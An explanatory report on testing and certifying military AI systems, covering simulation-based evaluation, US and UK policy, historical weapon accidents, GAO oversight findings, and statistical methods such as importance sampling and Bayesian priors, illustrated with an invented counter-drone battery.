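In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the AI's actual software runs on ordinary computers and a simulator supplies all its input. These tests are cheap, and developers can run thousands overnight. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers install the same software on the computer it will use in the field and connect it to other real parts, such as the launcher's controls. A simulator still replaces the outside world. Because real hardware works at its own speed, these tests have to run in real time.

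Changing the computer can expose serious faults. Suppose the battery's classifier takes 0.05 seconds per update on an office computer and 0.3 seconds on the one in the shelter, and the radar updates every track once a second. With eight tracks, the office computer has 0.4 seconds of work to do each second, so it keeps up. The shelter's computer has 2.4 seconds of work to do each second. After 10 seconds it has processed 33 of 80 updates, and the newest one will wait about 14 seconds for a label. A software-in-the-loop test would show this only if somebody had already measured the delay.

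Engineers may also shrink a model to fit a small computer, usually by storing its parameters with fewer digits. If the original classifier gives a track a confidence of 0.51 for "friendly drone" and 0.49 for "hostile drone", the rounding can change its label from friendly to hostile. The Department requires evaluators to consider such effects when developers compress a model or convert it for another platform.

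A *mixed live-virtual test* combines real equipment with simulated objects. The battery's real radar might track one real target drone while a computer adds seven simulated ones, so the crew faces a mass attack for the price of one drone. The Department requires test organisations to combine live systems with simulations, partly so that they can explore failures safely.

The results depend on where the simulated drones enter the system. If the computer adds them to the console, the crew handles eight tracks but the radar follows only one object. The test then gives good evidence about the crew but none about how the radar performs when overloaded. Engineers could instead feed artificial echoes into the radar's receiver, which would be more realistic but much harder.

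### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by experimental software, with pilots on board who can take over. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to move AI pilots from simulated dogfights to real flight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the teams used software-in-the-loop simulation, then hardware-in-the-loop simulation and constructive modelling, before they flew.

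The AI first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, in several sorties against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA said that the team had met no major problems but had found some differences from the simulated results, as it expected. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, and DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The pilots on board did not have to take over from the AI during the dogfights.

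In the programme's first year of flying, DARPA counted 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Developers could evidently find a fault in the air, correct it, check the correction in simulation and fly again quickly, which is the purpose of a prototype stage. But the last flights tested different software from the first, so the 21 flights provide little evidence of how reliable any single version was.

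DARPA has not disclosed who won the dogfights or published a list of the differences between simulation and flight, so outsiders can't judge how well the simulator predicted the AI's behaviour in the air. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that AI pilots developed largely in simulation could fly a real fighter close to another one under supervision.

The test conditions were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, by an Air Force test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested surroundings, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air combat. The teams also had to use a fixed training method and a fixed set of inputs, commands and tasks. Fixed inputs and commands make the AI pilots easier to compare and safer to fly, but the test pilot warns that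 such limits may cause more trouble as AI has to deal with real sensors and more varied missions. Two later US programmes address some of these gaps. One studies air combat among several AI-controlled aircraft with incomplete information, and the other plans to use F-16s with operational equipment as test aircraft.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is also buying *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics began flight tests of its YFQ-42A in August 2025 and Anduril began flying its YFQ-44A in October. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that in July 2026 the Anduril aircraft fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a target that existed only as data.

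DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) describes how the Air Force built up to this shot in steps. The aircraft first carried missiles without releasing them while engineers collected data on how it handled. Before firing a missile, the testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and used a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands exactly. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that firing the missile let the Air Force validate its digital models with real data.

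The YFQ-42A followed in November, over the Navy's China Lake range in California. It also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, but Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that its missile came from an internal weapons bay. An internal bay makes the aircraft harder to detect. It also creates more ways for the simulation to be wrong, because the doors have to open in fast-moving air and the missile has to drop clear before it ignites.

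A shot at a digital target tests the chain from the operator's command to the missile's release, and shows whether the missile leaves the aircraft as the model predicted. It can't show that the aircraft's sensors would find a real enemy, because the testers supplied the target. It also doesn't test an AI's decision to fire, which the Air Force reserves for a human operator. White added that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits the pilot sets. Tests of the human-machine team will therefore have to cover how well pilots set those limits.

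The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, a month before the first missile shot and five months before the second. Ordering early saves time, and the Air Force has said it wants to break with traditional procurement. But if a later test exposes a serious fault, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both types were due to join an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, where they could fly with the Air Force's existing aircraft.

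### Operational test, production and updates

In operational testing, testers simulate attacks that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, as in the F-35 trials, and use live trials to check the simulation.

The testers evaluated a few batteries, but the army receives hundreds, and these production units may differ from the prototypes. If a new supplier's parts make the later radars slightly more sensitive, their echoes will differ from those in the classifier's training data, and the accuracy measured on the prototypes may no longer apply. A factory can play the same recorded attacks into every finished unit and compare the labels the classifier assigns. This check bypasses the radar, so the factory also has to test each radar by pointing it at a reflector of known size.

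After a software update, testers repeat the whole process on a smaller scale. *Regression testing* repeats earlier tests to check whether a change broke something that used to work. A learned model's overall score can improve even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose the old classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 recorded tracks and the new one mislabels 18. If the update fixed 14 of the old errors, it also introduced 12 new ones. A crew that had learned to distrust the old classifier around large birds would then have to learn where the new one makes mistakes.

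The Department requires testers to automate as much of this work as they can, and it wants the independent test set to grow over time. Test plans must also state how often developers train the model and whether they do so during a test event. If they retrain the classifier halfway through a trial of 20 live shots, the army has tested two different systems with 10 shots each. Programme managers must list in advance which changes will trigger new operational tests. For the battery, one sensible trigger would be any increase in friendly drones labelled hostile, even if total accuracy improves.

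### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against opponents who adapt. After a software change, regression tests must show that the safety features still work. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The invented battery would count as semi-autonomous because its operators approve every target. It would need the tests but not the senior approval.

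For operational tests, the 2024 manual adds that a programme's test strategy has to explain how simulation will cover rare and dangerous conditions, how testers will evaluate the human-machine team, and how the force will notice changes that call for more testing. The strategy also has to include a *model card*, a short document on what a model can do, where it fails and how developers measured this.

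But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Department says it will extend the manual to both when test procedures for them mature. At least one AlphaDogfight team trained its AI pilot by reinforcement learning, and planning aids built on language models use generative AI, so the most detailed testing rules do not cover two of the most ambitious military uses of AI. The directive still covers any weapon that uses either technique.

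The Department's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing fill part of the gap, since the one on autonomous systems covers machine learning in general. That guidebook recommends repeated testing from early development onwards, extensive simulation, and mixed live, virtual and constructive tests, but states that it "is not a directive".

The UK's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, including office software and weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for compliance. A single policy avoids the American problem of a system that neither of two documents covers, but it can't be as specific about any one kind of test.

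### When users see the software too late

All these rules call for early testing. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that armed forces have often tested late and that people have died as a result. He criticises the *waterfall model*, in which the buyer writes the requirements and the contractor then designs, programs and tests the software in that order. Operators try the software only near the end, when major changes cost too much.

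Ding thinks this makes accidents more likely in three ways: contractors design confusing screens, overlook ways soldiers will really use the system, and leave known faults in place because it is too late to fix them. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that found 70 to 90% of the decisions affecting safety were made at the concept stage.

He contrasts this theory with two older ones. According to *normal accidents theory*, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and leave no time to recover from small errors. According to *high reliability theory*, organisations can prevent them through experience, training and a culture of safety. Ding argues that both start too late, after the software has entered service.

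In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare numbers taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA with combat experience, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy's review of the requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

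Ding also gives evidence that people knew about the weak testing before the accident. Congressional auditors finished their interviews on Aegis in March 1988, four months before the shootdown. They found that crews in sea tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. Such tests can't show how operators behave when an unexpected civilian aircraft appears.

Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. An operator who asked about the old number would have read a real descent by the wrong aircraft, and Jaffe's indicator would have made the mistake more convincing. Ding replies that the system should have warned operators when it changed a number. That is a good criticism of the design, but it is less clear that ordinary users would have asked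 for such a warning during development.

**Patriot, 1991 and 2003.** In the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction that binary numbers can't store exactly, and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was 0.34 seconds, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. An hour-long test would have shown an error of about 6 metres. Specialists had already written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted soldiers would run the computer that long without restarting it. The testers should have included hours since the last restart in their list of factors, and operators could have told them to include it.

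In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot destroyed a battery whose radar had locked on to his plane. These were three of the system's 12 engagements in the war. Operators already knew from exercises that the system was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemies. A Pentagon task force later wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. This supports Ding's point about known faults, but users had reported the problem, so it also shows that feedback alone isn't enough. Tight budgets or other priorities could have delayed the repair under any method of development. Ding concedes that the loss of the American aircraft fits normal accidents theory better, because nearby radars interfered with each other and produced false missile tracks.

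In 2017, the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force organisation that develops software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. He argues that this approach reduced safety risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

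The cases make Ding's mechanism believable, but they can't show how much it raises the risk of accidents. Three of the four main cases are accidents, and many weapons that contractors built with the waterfall model never had an accident. The one success was airlift software, which differs from an air-defence system in many ways besides how it was developed. All four cases are American, which Ding explains by his access to records and interviewees. A stronger test would compare accidents per hour of operation across many programmes with early and late user involvement.

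An army doesn't need to wait for that study, because early user tests are cheap. Ten soldiers at a cardboard console with simulated tracks might notice within a day that the battery's flight list is on the wrong screen. Moving the list after operational testing could require new software, new training and another accreditation.

### The dispute over speed

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that prioritises speed. It set new timelines, required the armed forces to measure how AI affects their missions, and let officials waive testing requirements not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

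Delaying deployment does lead to losses that testers rarely count. If enemy drones destroy two parked aircraft a month and the battery in its present state would prevent half of these losses, another year of testing would mean losing 12 aircraft that the battery could have saved. Many commanders would deploy it even if it would also shoot down one friendly drone a month. They would probably refuse if it would shoot down one crewed transport a year. Without testing, however, they may not know which of these risks they are accepting.

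Ding's argument also gives some support to advocates of fast deployment. If late feedback from users causes accidents, soldiers should get the software early, and exercises and combat can provide what no simulator has, including an enemy who wants to win. But feedback from the field helps only when somebody records it and the developers act on it. In combat, nobody logs the true identity of every track or repeats the same attack with the AI switched off. An air defense crew that shoots down an unidentified drone may count it as a success when the drone was friendly. Exercises have better records, but safety rules exclude the most dangerous conditions. Field results are therefore useful for checking simulated results but can't adequately replace them.

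In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the independent test office, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work and performed tasks the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Five months earlier, the office's director, Douglas Schmidt, had approved the AI testing manual, which makes DOT&E responsible for approving exceptions in the programmes it oversees. The smaller office has less time to examine each request for an exception, and commanders now have more reason to ask for one.

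Critics of the strategy argue that testing and speed are compatible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. Operators need to know a system's limits to decide when to use it, and they learn those limits through testing. In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they feared the Pentagon had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

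GAO has taken a similar position. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops would get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Some testing rules are surely obsolete, and a power to waive them could be useful. The case for waiving a rule is strongest when testers can name the evidence that will replace it.

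### The 2026 review of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how Pentagon AI projects follow the Department's own principles. The Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO chose one from each of ten parts of the Department and surveyed an official about each use. The ten uses included automatic target recognition and *agentic AI*, software that carries out tasks in several steps by itself.

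Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the Department's six principles for responsible AI, which include testing and verification. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a stronger version of this last finding, in which none of the four projects' requirements matched any of the principles. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were still at an early stage.

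The four projects that reported no risks may deserve more attention than the six that reported some, because identifying risks is part of a team's job. The answers about requirements are more worrying than those about risks, because contractors build to the requirements and testers test against them. If the battery's requirements don't mention friendly aircraft, a supplier could meet all of them with a system that shoots down friendly aircraft.

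Ten projects also can't represent 378. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials described their own projects, and the survey did not measure how well anyone had tested the systems. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that the principles come from a memo, not a department instruction.

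GAO's findings about the Department as a whole don't depend on that small sample. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks to put its principles into practice, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for the tasks had filled three of its ten posts. A council for sharing advice among the armed services and agencies did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four of these organisations had problems that they thought more cooperation would have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. By 22 October it had done neither, and officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was reorganising.

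## Turning simulation results into risk estimates

Whoever approves the counter-drone battery for service has to accept some chance that it will kill people on its own side. Simulation can help estimate that chance, but officials also need an agreed scale for judging whether it is too high.

### The risk matrix

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a wrong "hostile drone" label on a friendly aircraft. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how probable it is:

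| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

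Any death is catastrophic, as is a loss of $10 million or more. A loss of $1 million to $10 million is critical, and one below $100,000 is negligible. Shooting down a crewed transport would therefore be catastrophic, a $2 million surveillance drone critical, and a $20,000 drone negligible. The percentages are examples from an appendix.

The US Department of Defense amended MIL-STD-882E in September 2023, and GlobalSpec lists the amended version as current (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test centre, still uses the standard's four risk levels as the starting point for its local rules (*The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program*, 2026).

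The "remote" band is very wide. In a 2005 presentation to NDIA, an American defence-industry association, a speaker explained that the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to lower the probability tenfold at each one. It therefore skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure from the munitions field that "seemed unapproachable". As a result, fatal accidents with probabilities of one in 1,100 and one in 900,000 get the same grade.

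The grade also depends on the period the probability covers. Suppose the battery has a one in 10,000 chance of shooting down a crewed aircraft in each engagement. That probability is "remote", so the risk is Serious. Over a service life of 200 engagements, the chance of at least one shootdown is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, which is "probable" and makes the risk High. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex therefore requires every analysis to state the period of exposure.

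Its rules also limit how far a human check can lower a hazard's probability rating. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1, so a hazard that depends on a person as a main safeguard can't be rated below level C ("occasional" in the Department's standard). In the matrix above, any potentially fatal hazard at that level is High. The battery has two operators, but both see the same wrong label on the same console, so their errors are not independent. Multiplying two error probabilities of 0.01 to get 1 in 10,000 would therefore understate the chance that both operators err.

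### How much control the software has

The standard treats software differently because it considers the failure probability of a single software function hard to determine and impossible to base on historical data. Instead of estimating that probability, safety staff grade the software by how much control it has:

1. *Autonomous*: it controls dangerous equipment, and nothing can be relied on to intervene in time.
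2. *Semi-autonomous*: it controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or it displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: a person or another system has to complete its commands, or it informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards exist.
4. *Influential*: it informs operators' decisions, but they don't have to act to prevent an accident.
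5. *No safety impact*.

The category and the severity together determine how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. If a failure could be catastrophic, software in categories 1 and 2 needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests. Software in category 3 needs the same work except the code analysis. A programme manager who leaves out work required at the strictest level must record the software's contribution to risk as High, then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

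The battery's classifier might belong in category 3 if its two operators have 40 seconds per track, because they can check the flight list and catch a wrong label before a launch. With only 5 seconds, they can't check the list, and category 2 or even 1 describes the system better. Human-in-the-loop tests can therefore change the category by showing whether the safeguards work in the time available.

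Code analysis is less useful for a learned classifier than for conventional software, because the classifier's behaviour depends mostly on its trained parameters. The standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, according to a 2023 presentation to NDIA. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in it (NDIA, 2024), and a new revision still needed further approval. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the US Army aviation and missile safety office's own version of the process.

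The software grade determines how much testing a programme needs. Placing the whole battery in the risk matrix also requires an estimate of how often the battery causes harm.

### Weighting the scenarios

Testers can measure the failure rate in each type of scenario and weight it by how often that type occurs in the field. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of engagements and the system fails in a share pᵢ of them, the overall probability of failure is:

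P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose an engagement fails if the battery shoots down a friendly drone. In simulation, this happens in 0.1% of engagements in ordinary conditions and in 5% in dense clutter, when birds, debris and buildings fill the radar with unwanted echoes. If clutter makes up 1% of engagements, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. If it makes up 20%, the rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%. The same battery is therefore about seven times as likely to fail where clutter is common. For a $2 million friendly drone, this raises the risk grade per engagement from Serious to High.

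Testers have to get the frequency of clutter from bird counts, weather records, past operations and intelligence about the enemy, because the simulator can't supply it. The figure may be wrong as soon as the battery moves to a coastal airfield with more gulls. Attackers can also change it by choosing when to attack, and if they always attack when the gulls are flying, the failure rate could approach 5%. Testers should therefore publish the separate rates with the total, so that each commander can recalculate the total for a different airfield.

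The shares also help testers decide how many runs to give each type. The estimated total is most precise when the number of runs in each type is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). For the battery, about 7% of runs should include dense clutter if dense clutter makes up 1% of engagements, and about 63% if it makes up 20%.

### What failure-free runs prove

Sometimes testers see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

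(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.1% per run, because a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. If ten crews are tested and none makes a wrong approval, the bound is 26%.

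To show that a failure is "improbable" as the standard defines the term, testers would need about 3 million failure-free runs. A real crew working nonstop at one minute per run would need nearly six years to complete them.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 1% of the 3,000 runs had dense clutter, the testers have seen only 30 runs in clutter, all without failure, and the failure rate there could be as high as 9.5%. At an airfield where clutter is common, the bound of 0.1% would no longer hold.

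The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 random seeds 100 times each gives 3,000 clean results but no more evidence than 30 runs, because the same seed produces the same run. Testers must also restart the count after a repair. If run 1,400 fails and the developers retrain the classifier, another 1,600 clean runs would show only that the new classifier's failure rate is probably below about 0.19%.

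### Importance sampling

Plain random sampling, which statisticians call *Monte Carlo simulation*, requires many runs when failures are rare. With n runs and a failure probability of p, the standard error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p)/(np)). To measure a probability of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%, testers need about ten million runs, in which they can expect about 100 failures. Even then, the estimate will be more than 10% off about one time in three.

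A thousand computers, each running a constructive simulation at 100 times real speed, could finish ten million one-minute runs in 100 minutes. A single hardware-in-the-loop rig running in real time would need 19 years.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability density of scenario x in the field, and let F(x) be 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The testers choose another density, q(x), that favours dangerous scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

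P = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The last expression is the average of F(x) × p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The testers can therefore draw n scenarios from q and calculate:

estimate of P = (1/n) × [F(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + F(xₙ)p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

Each failure now counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a friendly drone's transponder fails on one flight in 1,000, and the crew shoots down 1% of the drones with a failed transponder. The true risk is then one in 100,000 flights. The testers make the transponder fail in half of 20,000 simulated runs and see 100 friendly drones shot down. Each shootdown has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, which equals the true risk. This estimate is as precise as one from ten million plain runs.

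*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that importance sampling has attracted much attention in autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance. But the method can go wrong without visible signs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the sampling distribution q has to cover every scenario in which the system can fail. If the transponder fails in every simulated run, the testers will never see an accident that happens when it is working.

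Simulating too few runs in which a failure could occur is almost as bad. Suppose crews also shoot down friendly drones with working transponders in four of every 100,000 engagements, which brings the true risk to five in 100,000. With 10,000 runs in which the transponder works, the testers have a 67% chance of seeing no such accident. Their estimate is then about one in 100,000, a fifth of the true risk, and its calculated error is still only 10%. If they see one such accident, its weight is nearly 2, and the estimate jumps to about eleven in 100,000.

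Long runs make the weights even less stable, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If q makes each disturbance either twice or half as likely as in the field, the weights of two 50-step runs can differ by a factor of up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, and one failure can then determine the whole estimate.

The weights also depend on p being right. If jamming makes transponders fail on one flight in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the estimated risk from failed transponders is ten times too low. In tests with real crews, the formula can't correct for operators who check the flight list more often because they see so many failed transponders.

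### Splitting

*Splitting* leaves the probabilities alone and breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes this as decomposing a rare event into a sequence of less rare conditional events. For the battery, the testers could measure progress towards disaster by the distance between an interceptor and a friendly drone:

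1. Run the simulation 1,000 times and save every run at the moment the distance falls below 1,600 metres. Suppose 100 runs get that far.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from those 100 saved moments, with fresh random noise, and save the ones that come within 800 metres.
3. Repeat for 400 metres, 100 metres and a hit.
4. Multiply the shares that reached each level. If it was one in ten every time, the probability of a hit is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

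In the ideal case, 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total, give a standard error of 10%. Many of these runs are short because they start partway through the scenario.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that how well this works depends strongly on the choice of levels. Distance is a poor measure if the accident depends on whether an operator has looked at the flight list. The method would then discard a run in which the drone is far away but the crew has already dismissed the list, and copy one in which the drone is close but the crew knows that it is friendly. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) also finds some earlier methods ineffective when a failure is rare because it requires unlikely timing, such as a drone crossing behind another just as the radar skips a reading.

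Using too few runs at each level can also make the estimate badly wrong. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports this problem for subset simulation, a closely related method. If only three of the first 1,000 runs reach 1,600 metres, every later run branches from one of those three, so even 1,000 runs at the next stage would include only three different ways of getting into trouble.

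Splitting requires a scripted crew, because testers can't return a real crew to its state of mind at the twentieth second and let it continue 1,000 times.

### Why failures found by search are not a rate

Search methods such as adaptive stress testing also find rare failures quickly, but counting those failures doesn't show how likely they are. The program that Lee and colleagues used found a near mid-air collision in 18% of encounters because it had up to 2,000 attempts at each, whereas the probability estimated by random sampling was about one in 5,700.

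Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They consider the last of these important for acceptance and certification. It requires accounting for all the ways the system can fail, whereas search methods tend to settle on one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

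Search results can still give a minimum for the risk. If two different sequences of disturbances lead to failure, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.00005, the risk in that starting situation is at least 0.00205. It could be far higher, because nobody knows how many other sequences lead to failure. For the same reason, finding ten failures in one version of the software and five in the next doesn't show that the risk has halved.

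Testers can use search to prepare for importance sampling. Once a search has shown that dead transponders lead to accidents, they can make that condition more common in the sampled runs. They should keep some runs for other conditions, or the estimate will leave out the failures that the search missed. Estimation can also find failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that finds individual failures, including the most likely one, while it estimates their total probability.

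### Combining simulated and live results

All these estimates describe the simulated battery. *Bayesian methods* combine them with the few live results. Analysts start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they know about the success rate before the live test, and update it with the live data. A common type of prior is equivalent to a record of *a* successes and *b* failures in earlier shots. If the live test adds *s* successes and *f* failures, the new estimate of the success rate is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

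Take a simulator that predicts that 90% of shots will succeed, and a live test in which 17 of 20 do. The commanders want to know whether the true rate is above 80%. The analysts start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard way to express near-ignorance. They then have to decide how many live shots the simulation is worth:

| Live shots that the simulation counts as | Estimated success rate | Probability that the true rate is above 80% |
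|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 63% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% |
| 100 | 89% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% | almost 100% |

The 20 live shots are the same in every row, so whether the commanders can be confident depends on how heavily the simulated runs are discounted. The 10,000 runs should not count in full, because a single mistake in the radar model affects all of them. If they did, even 20 live misses would lower the estimate only to 89.8%.

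DOT&E warns against priors so strong that evaluators can learn virtually nothing from operational tests. It also requires programmes to plan in advance how the prior will be used in the evaluation. *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023) likewise says analysts should develop the prior independently of the data they are about to collect.

It often makes more sense to set a separate prior for each part of the system than to apply one discount to the whole system. The battery's simulator may deserve considerable weight as evidence of how an interceptor flies but very little as evidence of how a frightened crew behaves. DOT&E accepts that some operational tests can concentrate on what real use adds, such as the operator, when earlier evidence gives a good idea of how the base system performs.

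Analysts can also measure the discount instead of choosing it, by re-creating each live trial in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses these pairs to correct a large set of simulated results through *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the battery's simulator predicts 19 successes for the 20 live shots, of which 17 succeeded. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 10 points, so the analysts lower its overall prediction from 90% to 80%. This is below the live result of 85% because the live shots were easier than average in the simulator. If the simulator predicted 18 of the 20 individual outcomes correctly, the margin of error is roughly 13 points, compared with 16 for the live shots alone.

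The gain is larger when simulated and real results are more closely correlated. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real driving events at intersections with simulated versions and added several hundred more simulated runs. The resulting estimate of how close the car came to other objects was as precise as one from 807 real events. But the simulator had reconstructed the same scenes from recordings, and the correlation was 0.995. With a correlation of ρ and unlimited simulated runs, n pairs give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials, so at a correlation of 0.5 the battery's 20 live shots would be only as informative as 27 without simulation.

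Bayesian methods have been used in fields where full tests are scarce, such as nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2013) examined them for the Ground-Based Interceptor, an American missile-defence weapon with few flight tests. *Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016) describes how analysts can build priors from expert judgement or similar systems and add historical data. Three National Academies studies between 1998 and 2015 urged the Pentagon to combine data from several test phases. Yet according to IDA's *Improving Reliability Estimates*, nearly every published reliability analysis of a major weapon used data from only the last test phase.

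Analysts did this because the last phase usually tested the version closest to the final product. If developers retrain a classifier every month, analysts should apply a separate discount to the results from older versions.

### Following risk from version to version

In a guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends tracking major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, much as engineers plot an engine's reliability while they fix its faults. Testers fit a curve to the results and use it to predict when the system will be good enough. The guidebook gives no risk figures for an actual system.

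It cautions that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. Suppose the battery's failure rate in the monthly tests falls from 1.1% to 0.15% in half a year. The developers may have improved the classifier, or the testers may have reduced the share of runs with dense clutter from 20% to 1%. The curve looks the same either way, so testers need to compare versions on a fixed mix of scenarios.

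## Using simulation to manage safety before and after fielding

A failure rate shows how often the counter-drone battery shoots at its own side, but not what to change. Safety engineers use simulation to find out, in a cycle that they repeat for as long as the battery is in service:

1. *Identify a hazard.* The battery can launch an interceptor at a friendly drone.
2. *Set a control*, which is anything that prevents the hazard or limits the harm. Two operators have to approve every shot.
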